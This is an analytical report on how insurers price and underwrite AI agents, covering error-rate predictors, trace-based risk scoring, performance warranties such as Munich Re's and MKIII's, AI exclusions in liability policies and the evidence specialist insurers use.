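Old data can also make predictions worse. Morris studied ten years of results from 96 American commercial car insurers, treating each insurer as an account. Recent results were the main predictor for larger accounts, while smaller ones benefited from averaging over several years. The usual formula also gave small accounts too little weight. A typical small account got 16% when Morris estimated K from all the accounts together and 85% when he estimated it from the small ones alone. A model that jointly estimated the weights and how quickly old data loses relevance cut the prediction error by 25% (90% interval 7% to 42%). Since each of these accounts is an entire insurance company, the 85% doesn't carry over to a business that expects one claim a year, but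 the result is a reason not to apply a K estimated from large customers to small ones.

An insurer can partly work around the changing risk of AI agents by keeping separate records of how often an agent makes errors and how many of those errors become claims. When the vendor replaces the model, the insurer drops the old error rate and returns to the predictor. It can keep much of what it has learned about claims per error, since that depends largely on the company's clerks and suppliers. But this record deserves less weight than before, because the new model may make different kinds of error that are harder to catch.

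### Test results as a substitute for loss tables

Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, offer a schematic formula for pricing an AI agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

For the invoice agent, severity is $8,000, the probability of a claim is 0.0001 per invoice, and exposure is 200,000 invoices. If the other three factors are 1 and the margin is 35%, the result is the same $246,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin must also cover them.

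They would estimate the probability from the performance evaluations described earlier, which they call "quasi-actuarial data", until insurers have enough claims. They consider public benchmarks useful for a first look but less useful for pricing a specific deployment. To estimate how bad a loss could get, they propose red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They would measure exposure directly by how much the customer uses the agent, instead of by the customer's revenue. That seems clearly right for invoices, which are easy to count.

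A performance evaluation is only partly comparable to an actuarial table, because it measures errors, while a table of past claims also reflects everything that happened between an error and a payment. The invoice agent makes 50 errors for every claim, and testing the agent alone can't establish that ratio. Driverless cars show a similar gap between crashes and claims. Jang cites a study in which Waymo had eleven liability claims over 25.3 million miles, or about 0.4 per million miles, while the later rate of reported crashes was 5.59 per million miles.

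The remaining factors adjust the price for what the test may not capture. The system specification accounts for safeguards, the sector accounts for how the agent is used, and the accumulation loading accounts for the risk that one failure affects many customers at once. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

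Such discounts can count the same safeguard twice. Suppose the invoice agent has a filter that blocks suspicious bank details, and the filter was running when the insurer measured the 0.5% error rate. A 25% discount for the filter would cut the premium to about $185,000 without changing expected losses. Those losses would then take up 87% of the premium. The insurer should give discounts only for safeguards that the test left out, such as a clerk who approves large payments.

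### An underwriter with a noisy predictor

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, simulate an underwriter whose predictor makes mistakes. They propose a standard for payments by AI agents under which an underwriter can cover money that an agent handles before anyone can check its work. In their model, the underwriter's estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp,

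where p is the true probability, fn is the share of failures the predictor misses, and fp is the share of sound jobs on which it raises a false alarm.

This formula gives the share of jobs that the predictor flags, which can greatly overstate the failure rate when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the predictor misses 10% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of sound jobs, the estimate is 0.0009 + 0.04995, or about 5.1%. That is 51 times the true rate, because almost all of the flagged jobs are false alarms.

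Calibration corrects this. Of a million jobs, 1,000 fail, and the predictor flags 900 of them along with 49,950 sound jobs. About 1.8% of flagged jobs fail (900 out of 50,850), compared with about 0.01% of the rest (100 out of 949,150). An underwriter who had learned these rates from past results would charge, before loadings, about $18 to cover $1,000 on a flagged job and about 10 cents on any other. With the uncorrected estimate, the underwriter would charge $51 on every job, so a predictor that is quite good when calibrated would be useless.

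The uncorrected formula overestimates error rates most for reliable agents. For an invoice agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, the estimate would be 5.4% and the premium about $2.7 million instead of $246,000. In the simulation, jobs fail 15% of the time on average, and at that rate the same predictor would give an estimate of 17.8%. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about the agents that companies would most want to insure.

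Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs. The typical job put about $55 at risk, and a few put far more. The underwriter asked the agent's provider for collateral, which rose with the estimated risk, and charged the customer a premium for the part of the loss the collateral didn't cover. Customers relied on a noisy memory of 100 past jobs and bought cover if it seemed worth the price. Providers were more likely to refuse when the collateral was large, and customers then either cancelled the job or went ahead uninsured.

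With a perfect predictor and no loading, the underwriter lost $1,412. With a loading of 10% on top of expected losses, it made a profit of $3,419, and its highest profit, $9,431, came with a loading of 60%. The invoice agent's premium has a loading of 54% on this measure. The share of customers who bought cover fell from 45% with no loading to 13% when the loading doubled the price, and the reduction in users' losses fell from 61% to 24%.

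Under the rules Hua and colleagues set, a perfect predictor with no loading makes the premium on each job equal its expected payout, so the underwriter should break even on average. A deficit of $1,412 could easily be bad luck rather than evidence for their conclusion that a premium equal to expected losses can't cover the largest ones. Insurers still need a loading, because breaking even on average leaves no money to pay expenses or cover a run of unusually high losses.

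Missed failures were far more expensive. When the predictor missed every failure and raised no false alarms, the underwriter ended with a $67,483 deficit. The share of customers buying cover rose to 82% because the policies were much too cheap, so an insurer that judged its predictor by sales would have wrongly concluded that it was working well. False alarms raised premiums and collateral, which helped keep the underwriter solvent at the expense of reliable providers.

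This lopsided result also depends on using the estimate uncorrected. A predictor that misses every failure gives no information, but an underwriter who knew the average failure rate could still charge everyone the same price based on 15%. The underwriter would then face adverse selection, which is a serious problem, but wouldn't be giving cover away. Hua and colleagues say that risk modelling is the bottleneck for their standard, and their simulation supports that, mostly by showing how much damage a poorly calibrated estimate can do.

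### Pricing from a record of the agent's actions

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price cover using traces, which are logs of what an agent did during a task. They call the method trace-economic underwriting. It gives each action a risk score,

r = α(w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε).

Here α measures how hard the action is to reverse, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for permanently deleting one. The terms in brackets measure how much the action affects (β, which σ maps to a range from 0 to 1), how uncertain the agent was (γ), when the action came in the task (δ), and how clearly the logs would link a loss to the action (ε). The weights w depend on the type of work. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing scores zero.

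The score for the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average score for the worst fifth of actions. The probability of failure is then 1/(1 + e^−(6R − 3)).

In Xu and colleagues' worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and updates a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read files or run checks and score zero. The code edit scores 0.081 and the database update 0.621. They calculate a failure probability of 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. They add 5% of that amount, 30% of $18,327 (the average loss in the worst 5% of cases) and a $50 fee, for a premium of $12,324.

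That calculation counts only the database update as the "worst fifth", but a fifth of ten actions is two. Including the code edit lowers the probability to about 13%, which is also below the example's 15% threshold for a human check. A small ambiguity in a scoring rule could cost a customer thousands of dollars, so a policy that used such a rule would have to define it precisely.

The score is only a weak predictor. On 5,000 traces of coding agents, the method had an AUROC of 0.637 for predicting which tasks failed, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tools the agents used. Xu and colleagues accept the lower figure because people can inspect and dispute the score, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the score sets a price. But R alone had an AUROC of only 0.548. Converting R into a probability doesn't change how it ranks traces, so the method must use something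 besides R to reach 0.637. Failure to finish a coding task is also a rough proxy for causing an insured loss. In customer-service tasks, a trace with few risky actions can mean that the agent was stuck.

### How much of the pricing result was built in?

Xu and colleagues' headline result comes from a simulation of 25,000 tasks for four kinds of customer. They compared a flat price for everyone using a product with a price based on the customer, the task and the trace. The average pricing error was $17,700 per task with the flat price and $569 with the tailored one.

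Most of this probably follows from how they built the data. For each simulated task, they drew a hidden failure probability and added noise to it to generate the trace. They then calculated the "true" expected loss by multiplying the same hidden probability by an assumed average cost for that type of task. A score computed from the trace was therefore bound to be informative, and its rank correlation with the hidden probability was 0.948. R barely did better than chance at ranking failures on real coding traces, so there is no reason to expect a similar correlation there.

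Much of the gain doesn't require the trace. Under the assumptions Xu and colleagues use, the expected claim cost is $75,200 for a financial task, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work, and $300 for documents. A flat price at the average of $19,900 would undercharge financial customers by about $55,000 per task and overcharge the others by $17,000 to $20,000. These amounts match the subsidies they report. An insurer could remove most of these subsidies by asking what the agent is for.

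Another test applied the method to 1,000 real traces of coding agents, holding out one kind of customer at a time. The average error fell by between 69% and 99.6%, and for customers who only look things up it fell from $2,558 to $10. The agents' actions were real, but a fixed set of rules assigned each trace a customer, a failure probability calculated from R, and a dollar loss. The price used the same quantities, so close agreement shows that the pricing formula can recover the rules that produced the losses. It does not show that the formula can predict what an insurer would pay.

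An expert reviewed 300 of these labels and accepted 295 unchanged. The labels were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely, and the review could show only that the rules were sensible. Xu and colleagues describe their results as evidence about which pricing policies work better than others, and say that actual claims should eventually replace their assumed losses.

Because the coding traces record whether each task succeeded, the researchers could test the pricing without waiting for claims. They could set prices from the predicted failure rates and compare them with prices set from the actual rates, keeping the assumed cost of a failure fixed. The comparison would show whether the trace helps estimate the failure rate, which is the part of the price a predictor is supposed to supply.

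Better prices also failed to make the simulated insurer safe. Xu and colleagues compared a premium formula like Hua and colleagues' with their own, which adds a charge for the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Without outside capital or reinsurance, and with a loading of 0.3, a year's premiums covered its claims and administration in 1.7% of simulations under the first formula and 23.8% under the second. With a loading of 1, the figures were 4.5% and 79.8%, but the higher premiums drove customers away. The exact percentages depend on the assumed losses, particularly the enormous ones for financial tasks. Whatever the percentages, knowing the average loss precisely doesn't give an insurer the money to survive a year with several very large losses.

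### Preventing losses instead of pricing them

A premium moves a loss from the customer to the insurer without reducing it. Xu and colleagues therefore also used the trace to decide when to stop an agent and have someone review its work. Their rule calls for a review when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of the review, which they set at $20 to $220.

On the 1,000 coding traces, this rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks by 72%, to $3,069, while sending 18.8% of tasks for review. A cruder rule that stopped every deletion, database change and financial action sent 25.7% of tasks for review and left the average loss at $5,018. A panel of AI reviewers matched the first rule on losses but sent 51.3% of tasks for review.

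The experiment used traces from finished tasks, so the researchers didn't stop any agents. They assumed both the losses and the share of each loss that a review would prevent. The 72% therefore depends on how good they assumed the reviewers to be. The comparison between the rules is more informative because it shows that choosing reviews by expected cost can achieve more with fewer reviews.

The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent. The average invoice has an expected claim cost of 80 cents, so paying a clerk $5 to check every invoice would cost more than it saved. Invoices with new bank details go wrong 1 time in 10, which raises their expected claim cost to 0.1 × 0.02 × $8,000, or $16. If they make up 4% of invoices, checking all 8,000 costs $40,000. A clerk who caught 80% of the errors in them would cut total expected losses from $160,000 to about $58,000, and the premium from $246,000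 to about $89,000. After paying the clerk, the company would save more than $100,000, provided the insurer could confirm that the clerk was still checking.

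## Can a warranty be written on a predicted error rate?

The invoice agent's premium depended on how many errors become claims and how much each claim costs, neither of which an error predictor estimates. A performance warranty can avoid both figures, because the vendor pays if the measured error rate is worse than the promised one. The customer doesn't have to show that the vendor was careless or, in the simplest contracts, that any particular error did harm. The German reinsurer Munich Re insures vendors against the cost of such promises, and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cover requires no legal liability. A warranty is the closest fit for an error predictor because the predictor estimates almost exactly what triggers the payment.

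### What the contract has to define

Suppose the predictor puts the agent's error rate at 0.5% and the vendor wants to warrant it for a year. The two sides have to settle seven things:

| Term | A version for the invoice agent | The dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of payments with the wrong payee, amount or date | The vendor counts only wrong payees |
| Threshold | 0.65% | At 0.5%, an accurate prediction would still lead to a payout about half the time |
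| Test data | 10,000 of the customer's payments, chosen at random | The vendor tests the agent on clean invoices |
| Who measures | An auditor both sides accept | Each side produces its own count |
| Period | Twelve months, counted 90 days after they end | Duplicate payments come to light late |
| Payout | $160 per error above the threshold, scaled up to the full year, with a cap | The sides argue over what each error cost |
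| Exclusions | Prompts the customer rewrote; use for payroll | The customer changes the agent and then claims |

The smaller the audit, the more often the vendor pays because of chance alone. If the true error rate is exactly 0.5%, an audit of 10,000 payments will find an error rate above 0.65% (more than 65 errors) about 1 time in 60. An audit of 2,000 payments will find a rate above 0.65% (more than 13 errors) about 1 time in 7. A vendor that wants a smaller, cheaper audit therefore has to make a weaker promise or set aside more money.

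The warranty also needs a suitable metric. Mosaic, an insurer that sells this cover with Munich Re, writes the thresholds into each policy. Its head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* (2026): a property valuation within 10% of the sale price, or a tool that catches 98% of fraudulent transactions. But a tool that flags every transaction catches all the fraud, so the contract also has to limit false alarms. In the podcast *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Munich Re underwriter Peter Bärnreuther described a policy for a solar-power company that guaranteed its software would find 100% of faults and raise no false alarms.

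### The MKIII loan warranty

The best-documented recent example is a loan-screening tool from MKIII, a start-up with 11 employees. Munich Re's *Case Study* (2025) describes a model, trained on over 5 million loan records, that predicts defaults from more than 4,000 variables per borrower. MKIII sells the tool to credit unions and community banks, which still decide whether to fund each loan. MKIII's co-founder told the Financial Times that one employee spends three hours a day reviewing borderline applications and the tool processes the rest.

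Accounts of who insures the tool differ. Munich Re says its aiSure policy covers MKIII's losses from inaccurate predictions, and that a primary insurer in its own group underwrites the policy. Armilla AI (2025) says it evaluated the model's performance, fairness and robustness, then issued a performance warranty. Armilla is a managing general agent, which arranges and manages policies for the insurers that carry the risk. The Financial Times report, as summarised in Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?*, fits both accounts. In that summary, Munich Re covers the model directly, while Armilla tested it and helped obtain cover from reinsurers including Greenlight Re.

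So there seem to be two arrangements, one with Munich Re and one through Armilla. The companies don't explain whether both cover the same loans or which would pay first. It is also unclear who buys the cover. Munich Re describes the losses as MKIII's, but MKIII says lenders on its platform paid the premiums. Both could be true if MKIII passes the cost on to the lenders.

Armilla's chief executive told the Financial Times that the insurance pays if "excess errors" by the tool cause more borrowers to default than the model predicted. It doesn't pay for defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation. In its announcement, Armilla describes the trigger slightly differently, as accuracy below thresholds it has verified, and promises compensation for "verified losses". A lender would apparently have to document its losses as well as the shortfall in accuracy. Neither company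 has published the threshold.

An invented one shows how the trigger could work. Suppose a group of lenders makes 2,000 loans and the model predicts that 3% will default. The expected number of defaults is 60. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6.

A threshold of 75 is about two standard deviations above the prediction. If the model is right, there is about a 1 in 40 chance of more than 75 defaults. If the insurer pays $50,000 for each default above 75, its expected payout is only about $4,400, because payouts are rare and usually small.

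The real cover seems to cost far more than that. MKIII told the Financial Times that lenders had paid millions of dollars for tens of millions of dollars of cover, which would support hundreds of millions of dollars of home loans. Based on these orders of magnitude alone, the premium would be very roughly 1% of the amount lent, or $4 million on 2,000 loans of $200,000 each. Either the real trigger is much easier to reach, or the insurers are charging mostly for the possibility that the model is wrong or that many borrowers default together.

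### Separating the model from the economy

In a recession, borrowers lose their jobs at the same time and defaults stop being independent. If any two loans have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of defaults becomes

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]),

where n is the number of loans and p is the default rate. With 2,000 loans, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7.6 to about 35. The threshold of 75 is then less than half a standard deviation above the prediction. If a recession pushes the default rate to 5%, the lenders can expect 100 defaults and will almost certainly pass the threshold, even if the model still ranks borrowers as well as ever.

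A contract could deal with this by comparing the loans with similar ones that other lenders made without the tool. Suppose 3% of the comparison loans were expected to default and 4.5% did. The contract would multiply the model's forecast by 1.5, giving 90 expected defaults, and a payout threshold two standard deviations higher would be about 109. If 100 loans defaulted, the insurer would pay nothing.

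The difficulty is finding similar loans. *Mark III*, a listing by the lending-software company MeridianLink, advertises the tool as a way to approve borrowers whom lenders would otherwise decline. Those borrowers may have less secure jobs. If their defaults double in a recession while defaults in the comparison group rise by half, the lender can argue that a good model would have recognised the danger, and the insurer can blame the recession. Both would be partly right, so the contract needs a rule for such cases.

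Munich Re offers another solution in an example about a bank that values houses with AI. The insurance covers the bank's losses if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Losses from a price crash that surprised everyone would presumably not be covered. The bank could ask valuers to assess a random sample of the houses when it makes the loans, to settle arguments about what a human would have done.

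For MKIII, the boundary is hard to find in the public descriptions. Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes its policy covers. Borrowers who stop paying because they lost their jobs have surely changed their behaviour, yet the cover described to the Financial Times excludes economic shocks. Only the policy wording could resolve this, and it isn't public.

The answer matters because lenders buy the cover partly to hold less capital. MKIII's co-founder called this capital relief "the main value", and the Financial Times article *US mortgage lenders insure against artificial intelligence screening errors* also highlighted it. But lenders need capital most in a recession. If the insurance excludes recession losses, it shouldn't replace much of the capital that lenders hold against those losses.

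### Munich Re's record since 2018

Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. It now insures vendors' promises about how their AI will perform and companies' losses from AI they use, along with some legal liabilities. Bärnreuther says vendors bring in more business. Most are start-ups whose customers don't yet trust them, and computer security is the largest field. One client, Barker, values luxury goods that serve as collateral for loans, and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong.

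The insurer covers only "errors above expectation", as another Munich Re underwriter puts it in the presentation *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023). To set that expectation, Munich Re first reviews how the developers chose their data, trained the model and monitor it. It then examines the model's past performance, including stress tests and how results vary over time and between groups of cases.

*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to use past performance to estimate a failure rate, meaning the probability that a prediction will miss by more than a set tolerance. In the simplest case, the researchers, from Munich Re and Oxford, count the misses among past cases that the model didn't train on. If 40 of 1,000 valuations were more than 10% out, the estimated failure rate is about 4%. The full method,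 based on conformal prediction, makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. The researchers prove that one version's estimate is, on average, no lower than the true rate. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 records and four kinds of model, the average estimates were all slightly above the true rate.

When the researchers changed the mix of cases substantially, the ordinary versions of the method underestimated the risk. Versions that gave more weight to past cases resembling the new ones still gave cautious estimates, but the simulation supplied the correct weights, which an insurer would have to estimate. These versions also assume that similar cases still turn out the same way. That assumption fails in a recession, when borrowers with the same income and debts become more likely to default. Munich Re says it uses this kind of research in its pricing, but it hasn't published the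 prices or compared its forecasts with later results in public.

Its policies last one year, and its underwriters also consider how quickly the client could retrain a failing model. In the one loss that Bärnreuther described, a credit-card fraud model had learned that last-minute hotel bookings were suspicious. During the pandemic, ordinary customers began booking late, and the model flagged more legitimate transactions and missed more fraud. The client couldn't retrain it quickly enough, and there were "several small losses". Unlike the narrower cover described for MKIII, this insurance apparently still applied when an outside shock made the model less accurate.

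Little else about claims is public. Bertram said this type of cover has claims experience, but gave no figures. Munich Re's public accounts don't include the number of policies, the premiums, the claims paid or refused, or how often insured models have missed their thresholds. Eight years of sales show that an insurer can price a warranty on a measured error rate and find customers for it, but outsiders can't tell whether the prices were right.

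### When a warranty is a sign of quality

Start-ups buy this cover because a warranty can reassure customers who can't judge the product themselves. According to *Cyber warranties* (Woods and Moore, 2020), a warranty might work better than a certificate because it is more expensive for a vendor with a bad product. A vendor pays for certification whether or not its product is any good, but pays on a warranty only when the product fails.

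Suppose two vendors in the loan example both predict a default rate of 3%, but the true rate for the second is 4%. The first vendor has a 1 in 40 chance of paying and an expected cost of about $4,400. The second has about a 70% chance of paying and an expected cost of about $325,000. The second vendor would lose money by making the same promise as the first unless it could raise its price enough to cover the payouts.

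Insurance can weaken this effect. If an insurer charges both vendors the same premium, the bad vendor can offer the warranty as cheaply as the good one. To prevent this, the premium has to rise with the predicted error rate, and an independent predictor could help the insurer set it. Even then, customers don't see the premium. Michael von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI insurance team, told the Financial Times that the company will cover error rates "from very low to high" at a suitable price. Customers should therefore pay more attention to the promised error rate than to whether the warranty is insured.

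A warranty with many exclusions costs a bad vendor little. Woods and Moore examined 15 warranties on computer-security products and found that ten offered only to repair or replace the product. The other five covered some of the costs of an attack, with limits of up to $5 million, but their exclusions made them hard to compare. One monitoring company, for example, paid only for breaches by the most sophisticated kind of attacker, although simpler attacks are presumably easier to detect. Woods and Moore concluded that most of the warranties transferred too little risk to be a strong signal but did discourage vendors from exaggerating.

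Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, found somewhat more encouraging evidence in 13,600 customer ratings of 31 security products. Products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, compared with 4.46 for the others. The difference is statistically significant if every rating is treated as a separate observation, but only five of the products had warranties, and something else about those five vendors could explain the difference. Ratings also measure satisfaction, including with customer service, more than protection from attacks.

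Few payouts don't prove that a product is good or that its warranty is empty, since either could explain them. The security company CrowdStrike said in 2022 that it hadn't paid a single claim in four years of offering a warranty. Coalition treats this as proof that such warranties are largely marketing, but it sells cyber insurance and so has an interest in the matter.

### Late results and careless buyers

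A warranty also depends on someone finding out whether the AI was right. A borrower may default years after a one-year policy ends, so the contract has to include later defaults or use early missed payments as a substitute. Lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, so a warranty on defaults can't cover mistaken rejections.

Checking a prediction sometimes costs as much as the tool saves. The German company TWAICE estimates the health of electric-car batteries from data, with a guarantee backed by Munich Re. Carrier Management reported in 2022 that TWAICE's customers use the estimates because a physical test means removing the battery, which is slow and expensive. Customers who rarely run that test will find few errors to claim for. A vendor could solve this by paying for physical tests on a random sample of batteries.

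Buyers can also make a guaranteed tool perform worse. Because MKIII's lenders choose which approved loans to fund, a lender might fund a borrower it has private doubts about, knowing that the insurance may pay. Counting every loan the model approves wouldn't help, since nobody observes defaults on loans that lenders didn't make. The insurer could instead require lenders to record their reasons for declining approved applicants, and compare default rates between lenders. One security vendor in Woods and Moore's sample went further and required customers to give up the ability to change its product. Vendors can use vaguer duties, such as "proper maintenance", as an excuse to refuse a claim.

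### Payouts that don't match the loss

A simple payout formula avoids arguments about losses, but the payment may be far from what the customer lost. Fin, an AI customer-service agent, comes with a guarantee that pays certain customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month $1 million if it resolves less than 65% of them. It resolves 76% on average. Suppose a customer has about 250,000 conversations a month and each unresolved one costs $5 in staff time. Compared with a resolution rate of 65%, a rate of 64% would cost the customer about $150,000 more a year, and a rate of 45% about $3 million more. The guarantee would pay $1 million in both cases and nothing at exactly 65%. A customer just above the threshold would therefore have a good reason to send the agent a few thousand difficult questions to trigger the payment.

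TWAICE's guarantee instead pays customers eight times what they paid if TWAICE's estimate of a battery's health is wrong by more than 2%. Carrier Management takes this to mean eight times the price of the battery, but Bärnreuther describes it as eight times what the customer paid TWAICE for that battery. If the battery cost $8,000 and the analysis $40, the payout would be $64,000 on the first reading and $320 on the second. A $320 payout might not cover the cost of replacing a healthy battery by mistake, and a $64,000 payout would make an error very profitable for the customer.

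Paying a fixed amount for each error above the threshold, as in the invoice contract, avoids the sudden jump and roughly follows the customer's losses. But the $160 in that contract came from assuming that 2% of errors lead to a claim and that claims average $8,000. The vendor and customer still have to estimate the cost of an error, and the warranty only lets them agree on that estimate in advance.

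## What do AI liability insurers measure today?

Most insurers measure neither AI errors nor the claims that result from them. A liability insurer needs to know about both because a liability policy, unlike a warranty, pays only when the policyholder legally owes someone else money. Many insurers unintentionally cover AI losses, a growing number have arranged to exclude them, and a few specialists sell policies written for AI.

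### Writing AI out of ordinary policies

Older business policies cover many AI losses only because they don't exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago, and they responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and selling separate cover for it.

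The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use for general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional amendments, called endorsements, that exclude generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that form CG 40 47 excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition includes every agent built on a language model. But general liability policies mostly cover bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so they probably wouldn't have paid for a misdirected bank transfer even without the exclusion.

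A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley could matter much more for the invoice agent. It bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, as quoted by CSIS. Leung and colleagues list a Berkley exclusion of this kind for professional liability policies, among others. Suppose a bookkeeping firm has a policy with this kind of exclusion and its agent sends a client's money to a fraudster. The insurer could refuse to pay even if an employee had reviewed and approved the payment. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) criticizes broad exclusions in cyber policies because they too can defeat a claim that arose mostly from human error.

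Regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI from their policies. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' exclusion requests. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed exclusions, and that by mid-2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states. These figures probably overstate how much cover has disappeared, because an insurer can get an exclusion approved and not use it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

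Companies that lose cover have to look for it in a less regulated part of the market. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no "admitted" product replaced the excluded cover. Admitted insurers are licensed in the customer's state, and customers of other insurers may have less protection if their insurer fails.

An insurer can apply an exclusion without measuring anything. A company whose agent mishandles 0.2% of payments loses the same cover as one whose agent mishandles 5%.

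### Policies written for AI

The specialists' policies are small by the standards of corporate insurance. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues say the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much. Either limit would be ample for the invoice agent, which has expected losses of $160,000 a year.

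More AI insurance products became available during 2026. The London insurer CFC announced explicit AI cover across seven product lines in June. It added this cover to its intellectual-property policy in September, according to *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026). *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a separate policy that the cyber insurance firm Cowbell launched in November for small and medium-sized companies that use AI agents. The policy covers situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out.

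Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They listed 55 threats, such as hallucination, deepfake fraud and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or web page that hijack an agent). They compared each threat with 26 insurance products: 14 that offer AI cover, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position. Language models helped find sources, but people made the final decisions. When discussion didn't settle a disagreement, they chose the more cautious code.

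They coded 243 combinations as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. The other 969 had no public position, often because the product was unrelated to the threat. Insurers therefore claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of the combinations where they took some position.

That percentage is a poor measure of how much cover a typical company has. More than half the products in the sample were AI policies, and each product counts equally, so a start-up's policy has the same weight as an ISO form that any American insurer can adopt. The researchers also coded the ISO exclusion as applying to only three threats, although they expect it to reach further. If it applied to 39, as Berkley's does, and the extra combinations had previously been blank, the affirmative share would fall to about 49%. A table that the Geneva Association adapted from work by the broker Aon shows much less cover. It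 compares 14 AI risks with eight ordinary lines of insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded.

Leung and colleagues measured what insurers say publicly, not what their contracts would pay. If a product page mentions "hallucination", they code hallucination as covered, even though conditions in the policy might defeat many claims. They therefore treat their affirmative count as an upper limit.

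Broad cover also doesn't imply careful measurement. According to their public materials, AIUC covers 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla 30 and Testudo 22. Munich Re's performance cover applies to only 12 because it offers something narrower.

A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026, and found little relation between how many products cover a threat and how often it occurs. Seven products cover model drift, in which a system gets worse as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. However, public reports are likely to miss drift, because a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news. Drift caused the fraud model failure during the pandemic that led to claims on Munich Re.

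### What each insurer looks at

The specialists use quite different evidence to choose their customers:

| Seller | Main evidence | What it measures | What it would miss about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Certification, including simulated attacks | Controls and errors | How often real invoices resemble the attacks |
| Armilla | Evaluations of AI systems | Errors | How many errors the company's clerks catch |
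| Testudo | Records of AI lawsuits | Lawsuits | How well this particular agent works |
| Beazley | Questions about AI governance | Controls | How often the agent errs despite them |
| Ordinary technology insurers | Revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims | None of these, apart from past claims | Almost everything about the agent |

None of these insurers appears to have published the formula that turns this evidence into a premium, and none is publicly known to use an error predictor. AIUC and Armilla come closest to using one, because they test the AI systems directly.

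AIUC certifies an agent under its own standard, AIUC-1, before insuring it. One of its first customers was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?* describes 51 requirements in six areas of risk, along with thousands of simulated attacks. ElevenLabs says the certificate makes it possible to insure against problems such as an agent giving a customer wrong information.

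AIUC-1 requires more evidence of performance than its main rivals. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 requires agents to reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. Its rules on hallucination call for specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether the source material supports an answer. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (not the Insurance Services Office), doesn't mention hallucination. Three of the people who wrote the comparison work for AIUC, but they disclose this and list the standard's disadvantages, including that it is burdensome and changes often.

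Two agents with error rates of 0.2% and 0.8% might both earn a certificate, even though the second would have four times the expected losses. The underlying test scores would be more useful to an underwriter for pricing a policy, but AIUC's public materials don't seem to show how much those scores affect its premiums.

Simulated attacks also can't provide an error rate unless the insurer knows how often real attacks happen. Suppose 2% of forged invoices get past the agent in testing. If 1 in 10,000 real invoices is a forgery, an agent that handles 200,000 invoices a year will pay 0.4 forgeries a year on average. If 1 in 1,000 is a forgery, it will pay four. The test measures the 2%, but the number of forgeries depends on criminals and on how attractive the company is to them.

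Armilla's underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, according to insurance consultant Joerg Proeve's article *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* in Insurance Thought Leadership. These evaluations might be a good start for an error predictor, but only if Armilla tested many of the systems on the same tasks, because results from a loan model and a customer-service chatbot would have little in common.

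Testudo uses records of AI lawsuits, which reflect the later steps between an error and a payment that an error predictor misses. An underwriter could use them to see which industries attract claims and what those claims allege. But the records omit disputes that companies settle before anyone sues, and Proeve describes the dataset as still thin.

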